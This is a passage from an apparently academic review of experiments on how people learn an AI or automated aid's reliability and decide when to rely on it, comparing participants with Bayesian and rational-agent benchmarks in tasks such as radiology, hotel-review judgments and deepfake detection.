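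People doing the dot task also had nothing else to do. A nurse or pilot who follows an aid without checking may respond less accurately to the alarm but gain more on other tasks. Schuler and Yang's students, for example, followed more of the aid's messages without checking as the session went on. Their average tracking score rose from 156 to 202 points, while their score for detecting threats in photographs stayed at about 100. Their growing reliance on the aid raised their total by more than 40 points, a benefit that the detection score alone would not show.

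## Experiments on how people learn an aid's reliability

The participants in the dot task knew from the instructions that their aid was right 93% of the time, but most people who work with an aid have to find out how reliable it is by watching it succeed and fail. They may start with a wrong belief about the aid, learn too much or too little from what they see, or make a choice that does not fit their belief. Researchers cannot tell these errors apart just by counting how often people follow the aid, so they also have to ask people what they believe.

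### The Bayesian standard

Suppose a learner assumes that an aid's success rate never changes. Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, then takes a simple form known as the *beta-binomial rule*. Her starting belief works like a record of *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, so her first estimate is a / (a + b). After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, her estimate should be

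(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

A belief equivalent to having seen the aid succeed 8 times and fail 2 times gives a reliability estimate of 80%. If the aid then gets 6 cases right and 4 wrong, the estimate falls to 14/20, or 70%. A learner who adjusts the estimate by half as much ends at 75%.

How far a learner should move her estimate depends on how much imaginary experience she starts with. If her initial estimate of 80% is equivalent to having seen 80 successes and 20 failures, the same ten cases should lower it only to 78%. If it is equivalent to 4 successes and 1 failure, they should lower it to 67%. So an experimenter who knows only that she began at 80% and ended at 78% cannot tell whether she learned too little.

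The next table shows four people who watch an aid get six cases right and four wrong. The aid's true success rate is 60%, and each person working alone is right 72% of the time. Each must decide whether to hand the next case to the aid before seeing its answer. When the stakes are the same in every case, they should hand it over only if they think the aid is right more than 72% of the time.

| Person | Belief before | Belief after | Next case |
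|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 80% | 70% | Does it herself |
| Starts too high (19 successes, 1 failure) | 95% | 83% | Hands it over |
| Learns at half speed | 80% | 75% | Hands it over |
| Chooses against her own belief | 80% | 70% | Hands it over |

The last three people behave identically but need different help. Accurate information about the aid's reliability, given before the task, would help the person whose initial estimate is too high, and a running tally of the aid's results might help the slow learner. Neither would do much for the person who already has a reasonable estimate but doesn't act on it.

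### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured both how reliable people believed an AI assistant to be and when they chose to delegate to it. In the experiment, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten cases of each task, for a total of 7,200 trials, and the order of the tasks varied. The assistant was scripted to be right in 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the travel cases and 90% of the picture cases. In each case, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

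Before each task, participants also said how reliable they would believe the assistant to be if its next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. Under the beta-binomial rule, the gap between the two answers is 1 / (n + 1), where *n* is the number of imaginary cases behind the starting belief. Someone who starts at 80% and says she would go up to 82% or down to 73% has a starting belief worth about ten cases. Biswas and colleagues could therefore calculate a separate Bayesian path for each person.

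People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. The movement was 0.52 of the Bayesian step in the strictest analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in looser ones. Psychologists have called this pattern *conservatism* since the 1960s.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The strictest analysis used 3,430 updates, fewer than half of the possible total, because it excluded people whose hypothetical answers failed basic checks (for example, a lower estimate after a success). Even the usable answers are noisy, which makes the Bayesian steps calculated from them noisy too. Such noise usually pulls a regression slope towards zero, so some of the apparent conservatism could come from the method. The analysis also compares people with their own predictions, so someone who overestimates how much one failure would lower her estimate will look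 conservative when one occurs.

Updating half as much as a Bayesian can mean two things, and the difference between them grows with the number of cases. Suppose someone initially believes that an aid is right 80% of the time, with as much confidence as ten cases would justify, and the aid is really right 60% of the time. After 90 cases, a Bayesian's estimate will be about 62%. If a person takes half of the proper step from her current estimate after each case, she will be at about 66% and still moving toward 60%. If her total change is always half of the Bayesian's, she will be at 71% and will never get below 70%. After ten cases, the two estimates would be about 74% and 75%, so a ten-trial experiment can hardly distinguish them.

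### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues had specified in advance that a rational user would carry nothing over.

Part of this link may reflect people's general opinion of AI rather than their experience, because people who think well of AI will give high estimates in every task. Comparing each person only with herself reduced the link to 0.4 points per 10, which was indistinguishable from zero. But that comparison probably understates carry-over. Someone who by chance starts the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one, and her starting estimate in the third task will then look low compared with her start in the second.

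The random order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence, which shows that experience in one task has a modest effect on beliefs about another. For every 10 points of additional accuracy the assistant had shown in the previous task, people's beliefs about its accuracy started 0.9 points higher in the next. Someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% of cases right started about 5 points above someone who had just seen it get 30% right.

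Carrying trust over from one task to another may not be an error. A system that is good at one task may well be good at another, because the same developers built it with the same methods. If skill in two tasks varies equally between systems and has a correlation of 0.3, a user who learns that a system is 10 points better than expected at one task should raise her estimate for the other by about 3 points. She should start afresh only if the correlation is zero. The scripts in this experiment made the three accuracies unrelated to the order in which participants met them, but participants could not have known this.

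*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they had observed otherwise. That expectation is harder to defend once people have seen evidence against it. People also need a stronger reason to generalize from one system to another than from one ability to another within the same system. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

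### From belief to choice

Participants delegated more when they thought the assistant was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves, but both effects were weak compared with those in a rational agent. When a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, her odds of delegating rose by a factor of about 1.7. An increase of that size would take her from delegating half of the time to 63% of the time.

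Someone who rates herself and the assistant equally, at 70%, and has no reason to prefer either might delegate half of her cases. If her rating of the assistant rises to 90% and her rating of herself falls to 50%, she should delegate every case. In the model that Biswas and colleagues fitted to both ratings, this change only doubles her odds of delegating, so she would delegate two thirds of her cases. Many participants therefore seem to have chosen against their own stated beliefs. Some of this weak effect could come from the ratings, since a person who is "70% confident" of completing a task correctly may not mean that she expects to get seven cases in ten right, but the ratings would have to be very poor measures of belief to account for all of it.

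People's starting estimates of the assistant's reliability also varied, rising 7 to 8 points with each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Two people who differed by two points on that scale would start about 15 points apart, before either had used the assistant. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither has ignored any evidence she has seen.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

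In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues say the resulting loss of trust is greater than Bayesian updating would suggest, but they assume this without showing a calculation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes aversion as penalising a tool more harshly than one would a human adviser.

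It can be rational to lose more trust in a program than in a human expert after the same mistake. Suppose someone thinks that each is right 80% of the time, but her belief about the program is only as firm as if she had seen 5 cases, while her belief about the expert is as firm as if she had seen 50. If each then makes one mistake, her estimate should fall to 67% for the program and only to 78% for the expert. To show that people overreact to machines' mistakes, researchers would have to measure how firmly people held each belief beforehand. Choosing a human after seeing the algorithm do better is stronger evidence that people are judging badly, especially if they have seen many cases.

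Other studies find a preference for algorithmic over human judgment, which Logg and colleagues called *algorithm appreciation*. This preference is reasonable wherever the algorithm is more accurate. The same person can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion without changing how she learns. Under the beta-binomial rule, a failure lowers a high estimate more than a low one, so someone who starts with a high opinion of algorithms should lower it more when one fails.

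Anthis and colleagues tested how much errors put people off a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether they got to use it, and those who did paid that price instead of their bid. A person who cared only about expected money should therefore have bid 50 cents times the chance she thought the tool had of succeeding. The last column of the table uses that assumption to convert the average bids into perceived chances of success.

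| Successes seen | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

A 40-point difference in what people saw changed the implied belief by only 12 points. This could reflect very slow learning from a low starting point. A Bayesian whose starting belief was equivalent to having seen 9 successes and 14 failures would have made the same three bids, as might a faster learner who disliked gambling or expected to write worse prompts than those in the demonstration. Anthis and colleagues did not calculate a Bayesian bid, and the bids alone cannot distinguish a pessimistic starting belief from slow updating or from bidding too little for a given belief. The experiment shows that errors reduce use, but it had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that people judge machines by a harsher standard.

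The average bid was $0.23 when the tool failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 when it failed on hard ones, a difference well within chance. This is not clear evidence that failures on easy diagrams make a tool seem less predictable than failures on hard ones.

### How trust changes from case to case

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how much people's trust in an aid rises when it is right and falls when it is wrong. The 75 participants memorised pictures and then tried to recognise them in 40 trials, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After every trial, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points when the aid was right and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points when it was wrong.

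A Bayesian would show the same imbalance. If her current estimate of the aid's reliability is *m*, a failure should lower it m / (1 − m) times as far as a success raises it, which is three times as far at 75%. In the experiment, failures moved trust 3.1 times as far as successes in trials where participants' own answers were right both before and after the advice, and 2.6 times as far where both answers were wrong. A Bayesian would show these ratios if her estimate were between 72% and 76%, and average trust at the end of the experiment was 57, 74 and 82 for the three aids. The match is only suggestive, because a trust rating is not a probability, but losing trust faster than gaining it is not evidence of irrationality when an aid is usually right.

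People also lost different amounts of trust after the same mistake by the aid, which is harder to justify. Among people whose first answer was right and whose aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. Those who switched may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose, but this would explain the whole difference only if their estimate of its reliability had been about a third higher (81% instead of 60%, for example). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to *outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision by how things turned out.

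They also count it as a bias that trust rose more when the aid was right and the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when both were right (1.2). This might be reasonable, because a picture that the participant got wrong was probably a hard one, and success in a hard case is stronger evidence of an aid's skill than success in an easy one.

### When the aid itself may change

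The beta-binomial rule weights old and new cases equally, which makes sense only if the aid's success rate is constant. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with other accounts of learning, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with an aid's help and estimated its reliability after each of 120 to 160 classifications. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's success rate changed without warning.

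The main rival to the Bayesian account was the *delta rule*:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The beta-binomial rule has the same form, but its α shrinks as cases accumulate. Under the delta rule α stays fixed, so recent cases always count for more.

A version with two speeds fitted best overall in seven of the eight conditions. It assumes that a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than some threshold. With typical values from one condition (0.03 for the slow α, 0.38 for the fast one and a threshold of 35 points), someone whose estimates both start at 80% reports 78% after one failure and 31% after a second. A Bayesian with a starting belief worth ten cases would report 73% and then 67%. The same person can therefore react too little to a single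 failure but too much to two in a row, which an average rate of updating would hide.

Sudden drops in trust are sensible if aids sometimes break down or come under attack. A Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also discount old evidence, so departing from the beta-binomial rule is not always a mistake. But the possibility of change does not justify the conservatism that Biswas and colleagues found, since someone who thinks the aid may have changed should usually learn more from each new case.

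Strickland and colleagues also found that people learn in different ways. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted best. The table shows how these students divided among the models, as a range across the eight conditions.

| Best description of the student's estimates | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Delta rule, with one speed or two | 26–61% |
| Recall of a recent case, or of the overall average | 0–43% |
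| No change until the old estimate seems broken, then a jump | 9–37% |
| No learning | 7–47% |
| Beta-binomial rule | 0–9% |

Some students who did not learn may have been bored, but others may have had little to learn. The "no learning" model was especially common in a condition where the instructions gave the aid's past reliability as 90% and its actual reliability dropped only to 70%, for a quarter of the session. A student who kept believing the instructions would have been right for the other three quarters.

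Recent cases may count for so much because older memories fade. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a person stores each experience with an aid as a memory that fades with time but grows stronger with repetition. The person estimates the aid's reliability by averaging these memories, each weighted by its strength and its relevance to the present case. The model has no special mechanism for trust, but its estimates resembled people's ratings of a search aid that was right 70% of the time.

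Engineers model trust for a more practical purpose, so that a machine can predict its supervisor's trust instead of repeatedly asking about it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, collected trust ratings from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of search robots. Their model uses separate equations for good and poor performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises. They then group people by how strongly earlier trust persists under each kind of performance. The groups describe people's habits, not how rational they are, and a new user could be given the settings of a similar group.

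### Judging an aid by a single answer

People often see an aid's answer without any record of its past performance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

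If a participant thinks the AI is right 80% of the time whatever the face, its verdict should move her most when she is unsure. A verdict of "over 21" should raise her probability that the person is over 21 from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%. Participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident judgment, even in the group that had received the AI's accuracy figures. Kovach and colleagues point out that when an aid's reliability is unknown, there is no single Bayesian answer. A participant may think the AI is more accurate on some faces than on others, and with enough freedom in such beliefs, almost any revision can be rational. Revising a certain judgment is an exception, because a Bayesian who is completely certain never changes her mind. Participants who had put the probability at 0% or 100% often changed theirs, though some may have meant only "almost certain".

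Language models give people more information to judge by, because they explain their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a participant would rate the right answer higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These figures correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.3 for people and 1 for the models.

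Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People were also less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers chose similar numbers of questions from different levels of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. The full multiple-choice set had few low-confidence questions, so even someone who knew how accurate a model usually was would have overestimated its accuracy on this selection. The selection does not explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models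 are also old, and the overestimate may be different for current ones.

In this experiment, wrong beliefs about the model did little harm to people's choices. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. They knew so little about the subjects that even a model with 50% accuracy was usually more likely to be right than they were, so someone with a perfectly accurate belief about it would mostly have followed it too. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability improved people's beliefs but not their answers, because a person who rightly doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one.

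## Experiments that score AI-advised decisions against a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People have to choose before they know which advice is right, so the definition compares them with someone who has seen the answers.

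The usual definition can also lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people advised by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors in these experiments by outcome, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as over-reliance.

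Every error also gets the same weight. Accepting wrong advice counts as one mistake whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely, but following the advice greatly reduced her chance of being right only in the second case.

### A baseline, a benchmark and two losses

Guo's group instead considers a decision-maker who must choose, in each case, between her own first answer and the AI's. The *rational baseline* is the expected payoff of always following whichever of the two is better on average. The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of an agent who uses all the available information to choose the better source in each case. Cases where the person and the AI agree add the same amount to both, so any difference between the baseline and the benchmark comes from cases where they disagree.

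Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether a bone is broken in 100 X-rays. Sixty show wrists, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The other 40 show ankles, and the AI is right on 30% of those. The doctor is right whenever the AI is wrong, because the question has only two answers. The AI is right in 48 + 12 = 60 cases, so the baseline is 60%. An agent who follows the AI on wrists and the doctor on ankles is right in 48 + 28 = 76 cases. The benchmark is therefore 76%, at a reliance level of 60%.

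This rational agent still accepts wrong advice on 12 of the wrists and rejects correct advice on 12 of the ankles. By the usual definition, these are 12 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, though nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

Now suppose the doctor follows the AI in 75 of the 100 cases, chosen at random. She is right 55% of the time. The best anyone could do while following the AI that often is to follow it on all 60 wrists and 15 of the ankles, which gives 70%. The framework uses this figure to divide her shortfall into two parts:

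reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her score) / (benchmark − baseline).

The benchmark is 16 points above the baseline, so her reliance loss is 6/16, or 0.375, and her discrimination loss is 15/16, or 0.94. The table repeats the calculation for doctors who follow the AI at random, either more often or less often than she does.

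| Share of the AI's advice followed | Doctor's score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 76% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 55% | 70% | 0.375 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0 |

The doctor who follows 75% of the advice over-relies on the AI. But if she cuts back to 60% without learning that the AI is better on wrists, her score falls from 55% to 52%. Since she cannot tell good advice from bad, she would do better to follow the AI every time. So over-reliance in this sense is not always a reason to tell people to rely less. Guo's group acknowledges that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

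Discrimination loss is zero for someone who always or never follows the AI, because they have no cases to choose between. So a fall in discrimination loss doesn't always mean that people have become better at choosing when to follow the AI.

Dividing the shortfall by the possible gain makes experiments with different payoffs comparable, but it can make a small shortfall look large when the possible gain is small. If the benchmark were only one point above the baseline, a doctor who fell 21 points short of the benchmark would have a total loss of 21 instead of 1.3.

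### Estimating the benchmark from data

In a real experiment, the researcher has to estimate the AI's accuracy on each type of case, such as wrists and ankles, from a record of what each participant saw, the participant's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the truth. If there are only a few variations in what participants see, she can group identical cases and check whether the person or the AI did better in each group. If every case is a different text or picture, each group may contain only one case, which is too few for this comparison.

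Treating every case as its own group gives an upper bound on the benchmark, because the simulated agent is then right whenever either source is right. In the example it would score 100%, since one of the two sources is always right in a yes-or-no disagreement. The doctor who scores 55% would appear to fall 45 points short instead of 21, and the extra 24 points come entirely from knowing afterward which source was right.

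To get a lower bound, the researcher sorts similar cases into a limited number of clusters and lets the agent choose one source for each cluster. A single cluster of all the X-rays gives 60%, the same as the baseline, while two clusters that separate wrists from ankles give the true 76%. With too many clusters, the agent's choices start to fit chance patterns, so the researcher works out the choices from one part of the data and tests them on the rest.

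She also needs the best score possible at each participant's own reliance level. To find it, she ranks that participant's cases by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be. If the participant followed the AI in n cases, the agent follows it in the top n.

### Three experiments rescored

Guo's group applied the framework to three experiments from 2019 and 2021 using the upper bound, then confirmed that the conclusions held with the lower bound. In the first experiment, Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with varying amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that more help made people more accurate and more trusting, meaning that people accepted the AI's answer more often.

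The rescoring showed that people in almost every condition would have done better by always following the AI, and that the benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from doing so. Participants' own judgments added so little that the experiment could hardly have shown a person and an AI together doing better than the AI alone. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), on which the framework builds, states the general requirement that the baseline and the benchmark must differ for the displayed information to have value.

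People who saw the AI's accuracy rate did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Reliance losses were similar, but people who saw the rate had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the rate helped people distinguish good advice from bad. That interpretation is doubtful because the rate was the same for every review. People who saw it also accepted the AI's answers more often, which alone can reduce discrimination loss.

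Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance further. The researchers suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

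The rescoring confirmed that people in every condition followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this lowered their scores very little. They still scored well below the benchmark, mostly because they followed the AI in the wrong cases. A general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem and, as the doctor's example shows, might have made their decisions worse.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the rescored results, those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. This means they followed the AI closer to the right number of times but were no better at choosing when to follow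 it.

The AIs in all three experiments are old, and the losses would differ with better ones. The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not apply to someone who averages two estimates or gives a third answer.

### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

People who report probabilities can combine their own evidence with an AI's instead of choosing between them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how well professionals do this by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but no clinical histories, so the radiologists could have information that it lacked.

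For each possible abnormality, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists to read every case. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability exceeded 50%.

Comparing a radiologist's readings of the same case with and without the AI shows how it changes her judgment, but she may remember the first reading during the second. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases once, 15 in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it.

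The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Extra information cannot make a Bayesian with correct beliefs do worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined the two sources badly or misunderstood the AI. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate what a Bayesian would have concluded from the same evidence. They couldn't observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so they used the probabilities she gave without the AI instead. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from those probabilities,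 the AI's predictions and the radiologist's identity, and used its estimates as the Bayesian standard.

They described departures from this standard with a formula based on the economist David Grether's work:

log odds with the AI = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log odds without the AI.

The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio. A Bayesian has b and d equal to 1 and judges this strength given what she has already seen for herself. In the version that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87. At that value of b, AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves a radiologist only as far as evidence with a ratio of 1.8 should.

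Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*. If it had been the only error, the AI would still have helped, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only in cases where a Bayesian would too.

The harm came from a second error, *signal dependence neglect*, which is a broader form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model. A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, but the best-fitting version of the formula treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of it. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence of the abnormality. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow for which the AI usually gives 60%, then 30% is surprisingly low. A Bayesian would lower her estimate, while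 a radiologist who overlooks the overlap would raise hers. In the data, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas it would have lowered a Bayesian's.

The next table divides the radiologists' assessments by how much the AI's evidence would mislead someone who overlooked the overlap. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, and it averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment.

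| AI's evidence if one overlooks the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in radiologists' error with the AI | Change for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, no stronger than it should be | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 |
| Points the right way, but too strongly | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 |

The radiologists' average error hardly changed, because a large reduction in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly offset smaller increases in the rest. A Bayesian's average error would have fallen by about 0.08.

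Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given the AI's prediction, if a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's predictions. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

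Agarwal and colleagues did not plan the comparison of formulas in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the lack of an average benefit. The main results held under several other ways of deciding which diagnoses were correct, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The best division of work would change with a stronger AI or with radiologists who had used AI for years.

### Information that people leave unused

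*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The average team therefore fell below the rational baseline. This average doesn't show whether people followed the AI too much, too little or in the wrong cases. It also doesn't show whether the teams had much to gain, and Lai and Tan's participants did not. A team can fall below the baseline and still do better than the person would have done alone.

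Guo and colleagues developed a measure of the useful information that a person's decisions do not reflect. They calculate how much a rational agent who knows only those decisions would gain by also seeing a given piece of information. A large gain means that the person either never had that information or did not use it.

They applied this approach to data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the information available, and people's unaided judgments carried about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so even a rational agent who knew exactly how to interpret those judgments would have done better with the AI's predictions. People also made too little use of flickering faces, a clue visible in the videos.

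*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the approach, lists as a limitation that the approach measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. Real people may gain less, so Guo and colleagues ran an experiment in which 421 Americans estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to hide their meaning from participants. Its predictions therefore contained more information that people could not work out for themselves.

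Some participants saw no explanation of the AI's prediction. Others saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which shows how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted price. A third group saw SHAP with highlights on the features through which the AI added most to what people already knew. With the more informative AI, people's errors fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw the highlights, 5.9 when they saw SHAP alone, and 6.0 when they saw no explanation.

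Across all three groups, the more informative AI reduced errors by 6.2 points and the other AI by 6.0. With the highlights, the other AI reduced errors by only 5.3 points. If the groups were of similar size, it must have reduced them by about 6.3 points without the highlights, slightly more than the more informative AI did. People seem to have benefited from the extra information only when it was highlighted. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to written documents by training language models to describe information that people's decisions have missed.

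### Explanations and transparency

The highlights show where an AI's advice is worth having, whereas most work on transparency shows people how an aid reached its advice, in the hope that they will notice its mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. An aid called the Recommender gave correct advice on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. One display gave the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how it had adjusted those scores for hazards such as storms.

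With the simpler display, participants scored fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable. The fuller display removed this difference, and Gegoff and colleagues conclude that it prevents disuse of an unreliable aid. But a hit required participants both to accept the right plan and to say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so some of the missing hits may have been failures to spot a harmless error rather than rejections of good advice.

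People with the fuller display still accepted some wrong advice, which Gegoff and colleagues call misuse. They rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. The more reliable Recommender gave wrong advice on at most 10 missions in 100, so the difference is about one more mistake per 100 missions. People also made correct decisions about three seconds faster with the more reliable Recommender. Whether the extra speed justified the extra errors depends on how harmful a failed mission is, and Gegoff and colleagues did not calculate an optimum.

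Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Among students who were not shown its confidence, the fuller display raised the share of right advice they accepted from 85% to 91%. The share of wrong advice they rejected hardly changed, at 72% and 73%. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender, which the researchers treat as a possible drawback.

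A rational student would also have leaned towards agreeing, since three quarters of the advice was right. If all wrong choices are equally bad, the best criterion under the contingent criterion model is about −0.6 with the simpler display and −0.5 with the fuller one, where negative values mean a bias towards agreeing. The students' criteria averaged −0.25 and −0.39. Their bias towards agreeing was too weak with both displays, and the fuller display brought them closer to the optimum by strengthening it.

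### What participants could have known

The rational benchmark assumes an agent who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, which participants seldom know. If the doctor knows only that the AI is right in 60% of their disagreements, her best policy is to follow it every time. The framework would then give her a reliance loss of 1, although she has made the best use of what she knows. The benchmark is still a valid upper limit on performance, but the gap between it and people's actual performance includes losses from missing information as well as losses from using information poorly.

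Hullman and Hartline, two members of Guo's group, made a similar objection to research in this field with Kale in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024). They argue that an experiment can reveal a bias only if it gives participants enough information for a rational agent to identify the best choice. Of the 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those met this standard in even one condition.

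They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts which flights will be late, and participants learn that it is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, its warnings are right 80% of the time when half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time when one in ten is. Participants therefore cannot tell whether to follow the warnings. A researcher who calls it over-reliance when they accept a wrong one is blaming them for not knowing something the experiment withheld.

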